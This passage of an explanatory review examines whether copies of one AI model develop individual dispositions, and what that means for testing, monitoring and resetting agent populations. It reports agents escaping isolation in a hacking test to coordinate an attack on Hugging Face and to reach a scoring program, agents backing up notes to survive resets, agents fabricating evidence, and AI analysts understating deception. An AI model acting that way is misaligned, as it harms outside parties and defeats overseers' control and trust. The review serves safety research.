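|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Grid | Reshuffled | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven | Fixed | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Uneven | Reshuffled | 0.209 | 0.089 |

On the fixed grid, the agents cooperated 29.1% of the time on average. If each agent had cooperated at random with that probability, their individual cooperation rates over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 0.064. The actual standard deviation was barely higher, at 0.069, so there is almost no sign that some agents on the grid were more cooperative than others.

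The agents didn't seem to form habits either. They repeated their previous choice 57.9% of the time, compared with about 58.7% expected from independent random choices with the same average. People repeated theirs 64.0% of the time, well above the 53.5% expected by chance from their own average.

The agents on the fixed uneven network varied almost as much as people, but they also had very different numbers of neighbours, so they faced different situations throughout the game. Agents varied much less on the grid, where each had four neighbours. This suggests that much of the variation on the uneven network came from position rather than individuality.

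Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then repeated the game on the grid with temperatures drawn at random from 0 to 2. The distribution of the agents' cooperation rates stayed much the same. A second model, Qwen3 32B, also produced less variation than people did.

The comparison with people is uneven because, after the first round, an agent's prompt contained only the previous round's choices and payoffs. An agent therefore couldn't hold a grudge for twenty rounds, as a person could. The experiment is good evidence that copies without a lasting memory stay alike, as the theory predicts. It would challenge the Tokyo group's claim only if the agents carried private notes from round to round and their cooperation rates still stayed equally close together.

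### The model and the character

Comparing copies of one model with agents that run on other models is another way to judge how alike the copies are. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network where agents wrote posts and commented on one another's. Each of the 214 runs mixed two, three or four models, drawn from five open models of roughly similar size.

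Each agent had a persona made up of a name, a short biography and up to five old posts, taken from a real agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers moved the personas between models from run to run to compare how the same persona behaved on different models.

An agent's base model was a better predictor than its persona of how many comments its posts attracted, and this advantage grew as more models took part.

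| Models in the network | Variation explained by model | Variation explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were the most popular in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included them. When the same persona ran on Magistral-Small instead, with the other agents unchanged, its posts received 23% fewer comments. In networks of four models, the persona had no predictive value for agents left out of the calculation.

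The growing advantage may be partly due to which models were included. The four-model networks always included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular models, while some of the smaller networks included neither.

Popularity is also an indirect measure of disposition, because it depends on how other agents respond. The agents' writing is more informative. A classifier was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a text, and 90% accurate with personas it had not seen before. Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona. In 92% of cases, the closest match was the same model with a different persona rather than the same persona on a different model.

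Copies of one model that were assigned different characters still wrote more like one another than like another model assigned the same character. Each persona included a handful of short, old posts by another agent, which served as a kind of memory. This makes the result more relevant to individuality than one from an ordinary personality prompt would be.

A classifier could also tell copies apart using the same texts. It picked the right persona out of 43 in 33% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance, and did much better than chance within every model. The researchers had assigned these differences, but the result shows that different prompts can give copies recognisably different voices, even when their shared style is stronger.

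Similarity scores may miss this kind of style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts scored 0.111 if they came from the same model and 0.109 if they came from different models, so a shared style added almost nothing to the score when the topics differed. Without a human baseline, they could not tell whether a shared style adds more when the answers share a prompt. Until this is known, high similarity scores are weak evidence that copies lack individual styles.

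### Moltbook and Emergence World

Agents on Moltbook have longer histories than most simulated agents, and they meet thousands of strangers. But different owners set them up, often with different instructions and models. If one account writes about trust and another about platform economics, their owners may have intended the difference. Researchers could use the site to find out whether accounts stay recognisable for months or gradually come to sound alike. To learn whether interaction created the differences, they would need accounts with the same model, the same instructions and owners who left them alone.

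Even populations that mix different models may converge. Roytburg and Ippolito cite a 2026 study by Kong and colleagues, who found that conversations between different models narrowed in content over time.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) has more control over the starting conditions. Its agents live in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where they can hold votes, form alliances and read real news. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary, and notes on its relationships. These memories could preserve far more individual history than the five games in Ashery and colleagues' experiment.

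The researchers ran five towns for 15 days. Four each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed models. The towns started with the same roles and rules, but their outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. The differences were visible in the first week.

The contrast between the towns fits the view that the base model matters more than anything that happens to an individual agent. But there was only one town for each model, so luck could explain some of the contrast. Running several towns on the same model would show how much outcomes vary by chance.

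Emergence World does not test identical agents either, because each agent had a role such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. An agent that settled disputes for two weeks may have done so only because that was its role.

Agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran that model. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it. Copies can therefore act differently when they are placed among different agents, much as the regrouped mice did. The change may not last, however, since an agent that adapts to one town may adapt just as readily to the next.

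### Small differences among large ones

Much of this evidence is compatible with individuality among copies, because differences between copies can be real even when they are small compared with differences between models. For example, if researchers scored many agents for caution, the variance might be 9 between models, 1 between copies of the same model, and 1 within each agent from one occasion to the next. Differences between copies would then make up only 1/11, or about 9%, of the total variance in the mixed population. Among copies of one model, they would make up 1/(1 + 1) of the variance, giving a repeatability of 0.5, which is above the average for animals.

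The same arithmetic explains some of Roytburg and Ippolito's results. When differences between models add to the total variation, the share due to personas falls, even if personas have as much effect as before. Going from two models to four would by itself lower the personas' share from 8.6% to about 6.5%, which is most of the drop to the reported 5.6%.

Agents can likewise agree in public while differing in private. In the Tokyo simulation, the agents' messages converged on common topics while their summaries diverged. Agents that all settle on the letter M might also have different histories, one having failed many times in a row and another hardly at all. With a five-game memory, both would forget those histories. With complete records, they might keep choosing M but differ in how readily they trusted a new partner.

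The agents might also not differ at all. Yang and colleagues' agents did the same job when they had no assigned roles, and the Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards M even after opposite experiences. Copies need different notes to develop different dispositions, but the model must also respond differently to those notes. An experimenter could test this by letting the agents in a naming game keep their full records, then giving each agent the same unrelated task several times. If the agents with many early failures were consistently warier, they would still differ from the others despite sharing a convention.

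## What follows for systems that treat copies as interchangeable

People who build or study groups of agents rely on the homogeneity assumption in at least four ways. They test one copy and approve the rest, train one policy for many agents, predict a population from one typical agent, and count several copies as independent opinions. Lasting differences between copies would make the tests and predictions less reliable. The more alike the copies are, however, the less independent their opinions are. Whether a shared policy works well depends on whether the agents need to do the same thing.

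### Testing one copy and approving the rest

A developer who tests fresh agents learns how copies behave before they have any history. If the agents' notes later change how they act, as experiments that swapped agents' memories suggest, the test results will gradually go out of date.

Suppose 2% of the copies that have worked for a month have picked up a harmful habit, such as passing on confidential information. An inspector who tests ten experienced copies at random has about an 18% chance of finding one with the habit (1 − 0.98¹⁰). For a 95% chance, the inspector has to test 149. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody knows how common such habits are. Testing fresh copies would never reveal this habit, because they don't have it.

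The calculation assumes that a single test always reveals the habit. If the habit shows in only half of tests, the inspector needs to test 299 copies. The calculation also assumes that agents acquire the habit independently, although they often copy their neighbours. If agents work in teams of 50 and every agent in 2% of the teams has the habit, testing all 150 agents in three teams would find it only about 6% of the time. Testing one agent from each of 149 teams would be much more likely to find it.

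Testing one copy many times can miss harmful behavior that testing many copies once would probably reveal. Suppose a harmful act occurs in 2% of all tests. If every copy has a 2% tendency to do it, 149 tests of a single copy have a 95% chance of revealing it. But if 2% of the copies always do it and the others never do, the same tests have only a 2% chance of revealing it. A developer would need to change the model or its instructions to fix a tendency that all copies share, but could deal with a few bad copies by clearing their notes.

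Copies that develop no individuality and behave exactly as they did in testing can still fail as a group, because errors can accumulate when each copy works on the previous one's output. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the same model answered ten factual questions about the article. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss per rewrite was only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which a test of a single rewrite might easily miss.

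### Training many agents with one policy

Developers can train one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for a whole team of agents, which saves computing power and lets every agent's experience improve the same rule. LLM agents built on the same base model effectively share a policy even if nobody has trained them as a team.

Identical agents run into trouble when they have to divide work and nothing useful separates them, as in the symmetry trap. But Yuan and colleagues point out that sameness can also help, because agents that reason alike will more readily arrive at the same division of labour, while agents that reason differently may each arrive at a different one. In their comparison across DivvyBench, agents that tried to predict their partners completed 71.1% of episodes, while agents that had the same information but worked out a division from the scene and their labels completed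 99.6%. So a developer may be able to keep the shared policy and still get different behaviour by giving each agent a label and a rule for using it.

Lasting individuality creates a different problem, because a policy that has only practised with fresh copies of itself may do badly with copies that have long and varied histories. Hammond and colleagues criticise many theoretical results on multi-agent learning for assuming that all agents learn in much the same way. They also warn that an agent that learns to negotiate against too narrow a range of partners can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

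They recommend testing agents with diverse partners. For copies of one model, some of those partners could be agents saved at different stages of earlier runs, with their notes. The tests would then cover differences produced by experience, and they wouldn't require a second model.

### Predicting a population from a typical agent

One typical agent may be enough to predict a population's average behaviour, provided that interaction doesn't change it. It is not enough to predict how much the total will vary. Suppose *N* agents each make a choice with variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. Then

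variance of the total = N · σ² · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets equals 1 if the agents choose independently. For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.1, it equals 10.9, so the standard deviation of the total is 3.3 times as large as it would be under independence.

If each of 100 agents asks for a unit of computing power half the time, the average total is 50 units. If the agents choose independently, the total exceeds 65 less than once in 1,000 rounds. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the total exceeds 65 about once in six rounds, assuming the totals roughly follow a bell curve. A test of one agent would give the same result in both cases, because each agent still asks half the time.

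Mori and Johnson found that their agents overloaded a shared resource more often than random choices would have. They distinguish between sharing a rule and acting together. Copies that all follow the same random rule are fairly safe as long as their draws are independent. The danger arises when many agents reason similarly about the same recent history and so make the same choice at the same moment.

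Financial markets already face this risk. In the 2010 flash crash, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that such problems could become much worse if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that only appear diverse.

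Lasting differences between agents can instead make total attendance steadier, as when the same eleven regulars go to the bar every night. Predicting crowding requires knowing how much the agents differ and how closely their choices move together, which can't be learned by studying a single agent.

Recent work on AI safety has moved towards studying interactions between agents. A review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict dynamics such as collusion and cascading failures. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in certain communication networks.

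*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) proposes a way to forecast such changes. Pairs of agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss an alert before they see each other's choice, and each then records the interaction in a memory that holds the last five interactions. The method uses logs of ordinary interactions to predict the population's average behaviour under different levels of attack. It avoids relying on one isolated agent, but an average does not show which agents have changed, and a memory of five interactions can hold little individual history.

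A population may be easier to predict than its members. When Alisch and colleagues ran their fifty-agent world ten times, 32 of 37 measurements of the whole world met their standard for stability, although most of the lasting pairs were different each time. An observer could therefore have predicted roughly how contacts would develop without knowing who would befriend whom. Different models and persona sets produced noticeably different networks, so a prediction for one population may not apply to another.

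### Counting copies as separate opinions

When a developer asks several copies the same question, their agreement may add little evidence that the answer is right, because their errors can be correlated. By the variance formula, if the errors of 100 copies have a correlation of 0.1, their average is only about as precise as the average of nine independent opinions. Adding more copies can never raise that number above ten (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation), and with a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two. These figures still overstate the benefit, because averaging does not remove an error that all the copies share.

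*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, separates two causes of false agreement. Agents with the same training may make the same mistake independently, and agents that read one another's answers may give in to the apparent majority. The report recommends hiding the answers until every agent has replied and changing the order in which agents speak. These measures reduce conformity, but copies that cannot see each other's answers will still share their model's mistakes.

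Using several different models helps only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Different models can also mislead one another. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took this as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

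Individuality could make copies somewhat better advisers, since agents with different notes may notice different things, but only when their notes are relevant to the question.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated, but some of them found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used their main message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the research organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research.

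The agents started out similar but not identical. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had a task from the same benchmark, ExploitGym, with the same rule about which methods counted, but their tasks, budgets and starting times differed. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was by mistake impossible to solve as instructed.

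Timing probably explains much of why 700 copies joined the attack and 500 did not, so it would be wrong to infer that the first group had become reckless and the second cautious. METR identified 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. By subtraction, at most about a third of the other agents joined. Many of these others had presumably finished before the attack or arrived as it was winding down.

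The agents also had similar reasons for joining. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 wanted access to the benchmark's scoring program or information about it, but METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

Some agents did take on distinct roles. One sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agent that had started the board had the same task but much less budget left, so it handed over its notes. Budget and timing could explain why the later agent became a coordinator, without any lasting difference in character.

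METR also describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. This might be evidence of individuality, but a single refusal could be chance. To find out, an experimenter would have to restore that agent's saved state and offer it similar choices many times. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted access to it.

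The signs that the copies were alike are clearer. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes on the board independently, about five hours apart. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, yet new agents were exchanging messages again by July 8. This tendency persisted after the erasure, so it probably came from something all the agents shared, such as their training or the design of the test.

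The incident also shows that predictions based on a typical agent can fail. Within hours of one agent reporting a breakthrough, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. A forecast based on what most agents were doing that morning would have been badly wrong, even if they all had the same dispositions.

METR itself then faced the problem of getting independent opinions when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, including some from agents running on that same model. One of these analysts described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When METR had another analyst review the case, the second did not correct this and replied that the first might have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was. METR found no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose.

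### Testing and tracking a population

Reid and colleagues recommend that developers "test the system, not its components". Developers would run the agents together in their intended configuration for many rounds in a closed environment, since failures between agents often take time to appear. Early tests would use a few agents with a limited range of actions, and later tests would become more realistic. Testers would also introduce faults, such as corrupted messages or missing agents, to see whether the group contains the damage or makes it worse.

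Monitoring has to continue once the agents are in use. Hammond and colleagues recommend watching the whole network for clusters of agents and correlated behaviour, and introducing new models and updates gradually. If every copy receives an update on the same day, they may all start making the same new mistake, with no older copies left for comparison.

Records also have to distinguish between copies. Reid and colleagues recommend a persistent identifier for each agent, so that investigators can tell which of several otherwise identical agents did something. Investigators could also use these records to calculate repeatability. If a company only knows that "the support agent" caused thirty incidents, it cannot tell whether one copy caused them all or thirty copies caused one each.

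If experience can change dispositions, developers should also retest agents as their memories grow, scheduling tests by the amount of new text in the agents' notes rather than by date. Testers could work on saved copies, as Alisch and colleagues did, and should include agents of different ages and from different groups.

### Resetting memories and assigning roles

A developer can erase the differences between agents, rather than measure them, by clearing the agents' notes. To stop errors and false consensus from spreading, Reid and colleagues recommend milder measures, such as limiting how much history agents carry through a discussion and saving earlier states so that a group can return to one that worked. These measures should also remove or limit individual habits that agents keep in their notes.

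Resetting agents also erases what they have learned. Even replacing a full history with summaries lowered the performance of Choi and colleagues' small model. A developer who resets agents every night may get consistent agents that never become good at their work. A selective reset, which keeps facts and removes examples of behaviour, might be a reasonable compromise, although the two are often hard to separate.

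Clearing an agent's own notes also doesn't remove text it has stored elsewhere. During the Hugging Face incident, METR found that some agents apparently kept backups of their notes on the message board in case their working environment was reset. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had developed. In such a system, a new agent with an empty memory can pick up old habits by reading what others left behind, so the developer has to clear or check the shared files too.

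When developers assign roles to copies, some of the differences between them are deliberate, which should make those differences easier to test. Reid and colleagues recommend stating each agent's role for each task in its prompt, partly to keep agents from drifting away from their work. Developers can then test planners and reviewers separately instead of assuming that a result for one applies to the other.

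But roles need testing too, since they can hold a team back, as the Reviewer role did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A role also doesn't prevent individuality. Two reviewers with the same instructions but different memories could still come to differ in strictness over time.

### When testing one copy is enough

Testing experienced agents can be expensive. Alisch and colleagues used 32 high-end chips to run worlds of only fifty agents. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which is roughly $300 per transcript, and it still had to rely on unreliable AI analysts for much of the reading. Testing experienced agents may also expose private information in their notes, a problem that doesn't arise with fresh copies.

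The homogeneity assumption is therefore reasonable for agents that finish quickly and retain no memory. An agent that loses its context after answering one request has nowhere to store a disposition. Testing one such copy a thousand times is equivalent to testing a thousand copies once, as long as the requests are realistic. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' players, which saw only the previous round, barely differed on the fixed grid. Agreement among such agents is also the weakest evidence that an answer is correct, because no separate experience has made their errors differ.

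The important limit is how much an agent reads before it stops, not whether the developer has given it a memory file. Many agents in the OpenAI test ran for several days, and their transcripts often contained many millions of tokens. Such an agent may start as a fresh copy and accumulate a long history within a single task.

A developer could check whether copies diverge in a particular use with a fairly small experiment, giving a few dozen agents the same behavioural tests at the start and end of a typical job and repeating each test several times. If the agents' results at the end differ from each other no more than one agent's repeated results do, large lasting differences are unlikely for jobs of that length. A small sample could still miss a habit that only 2% of agents acquire, so for dangerous behaviour the developer would need to test at least 149 agents to have a 95% chance of including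 one with the habit.
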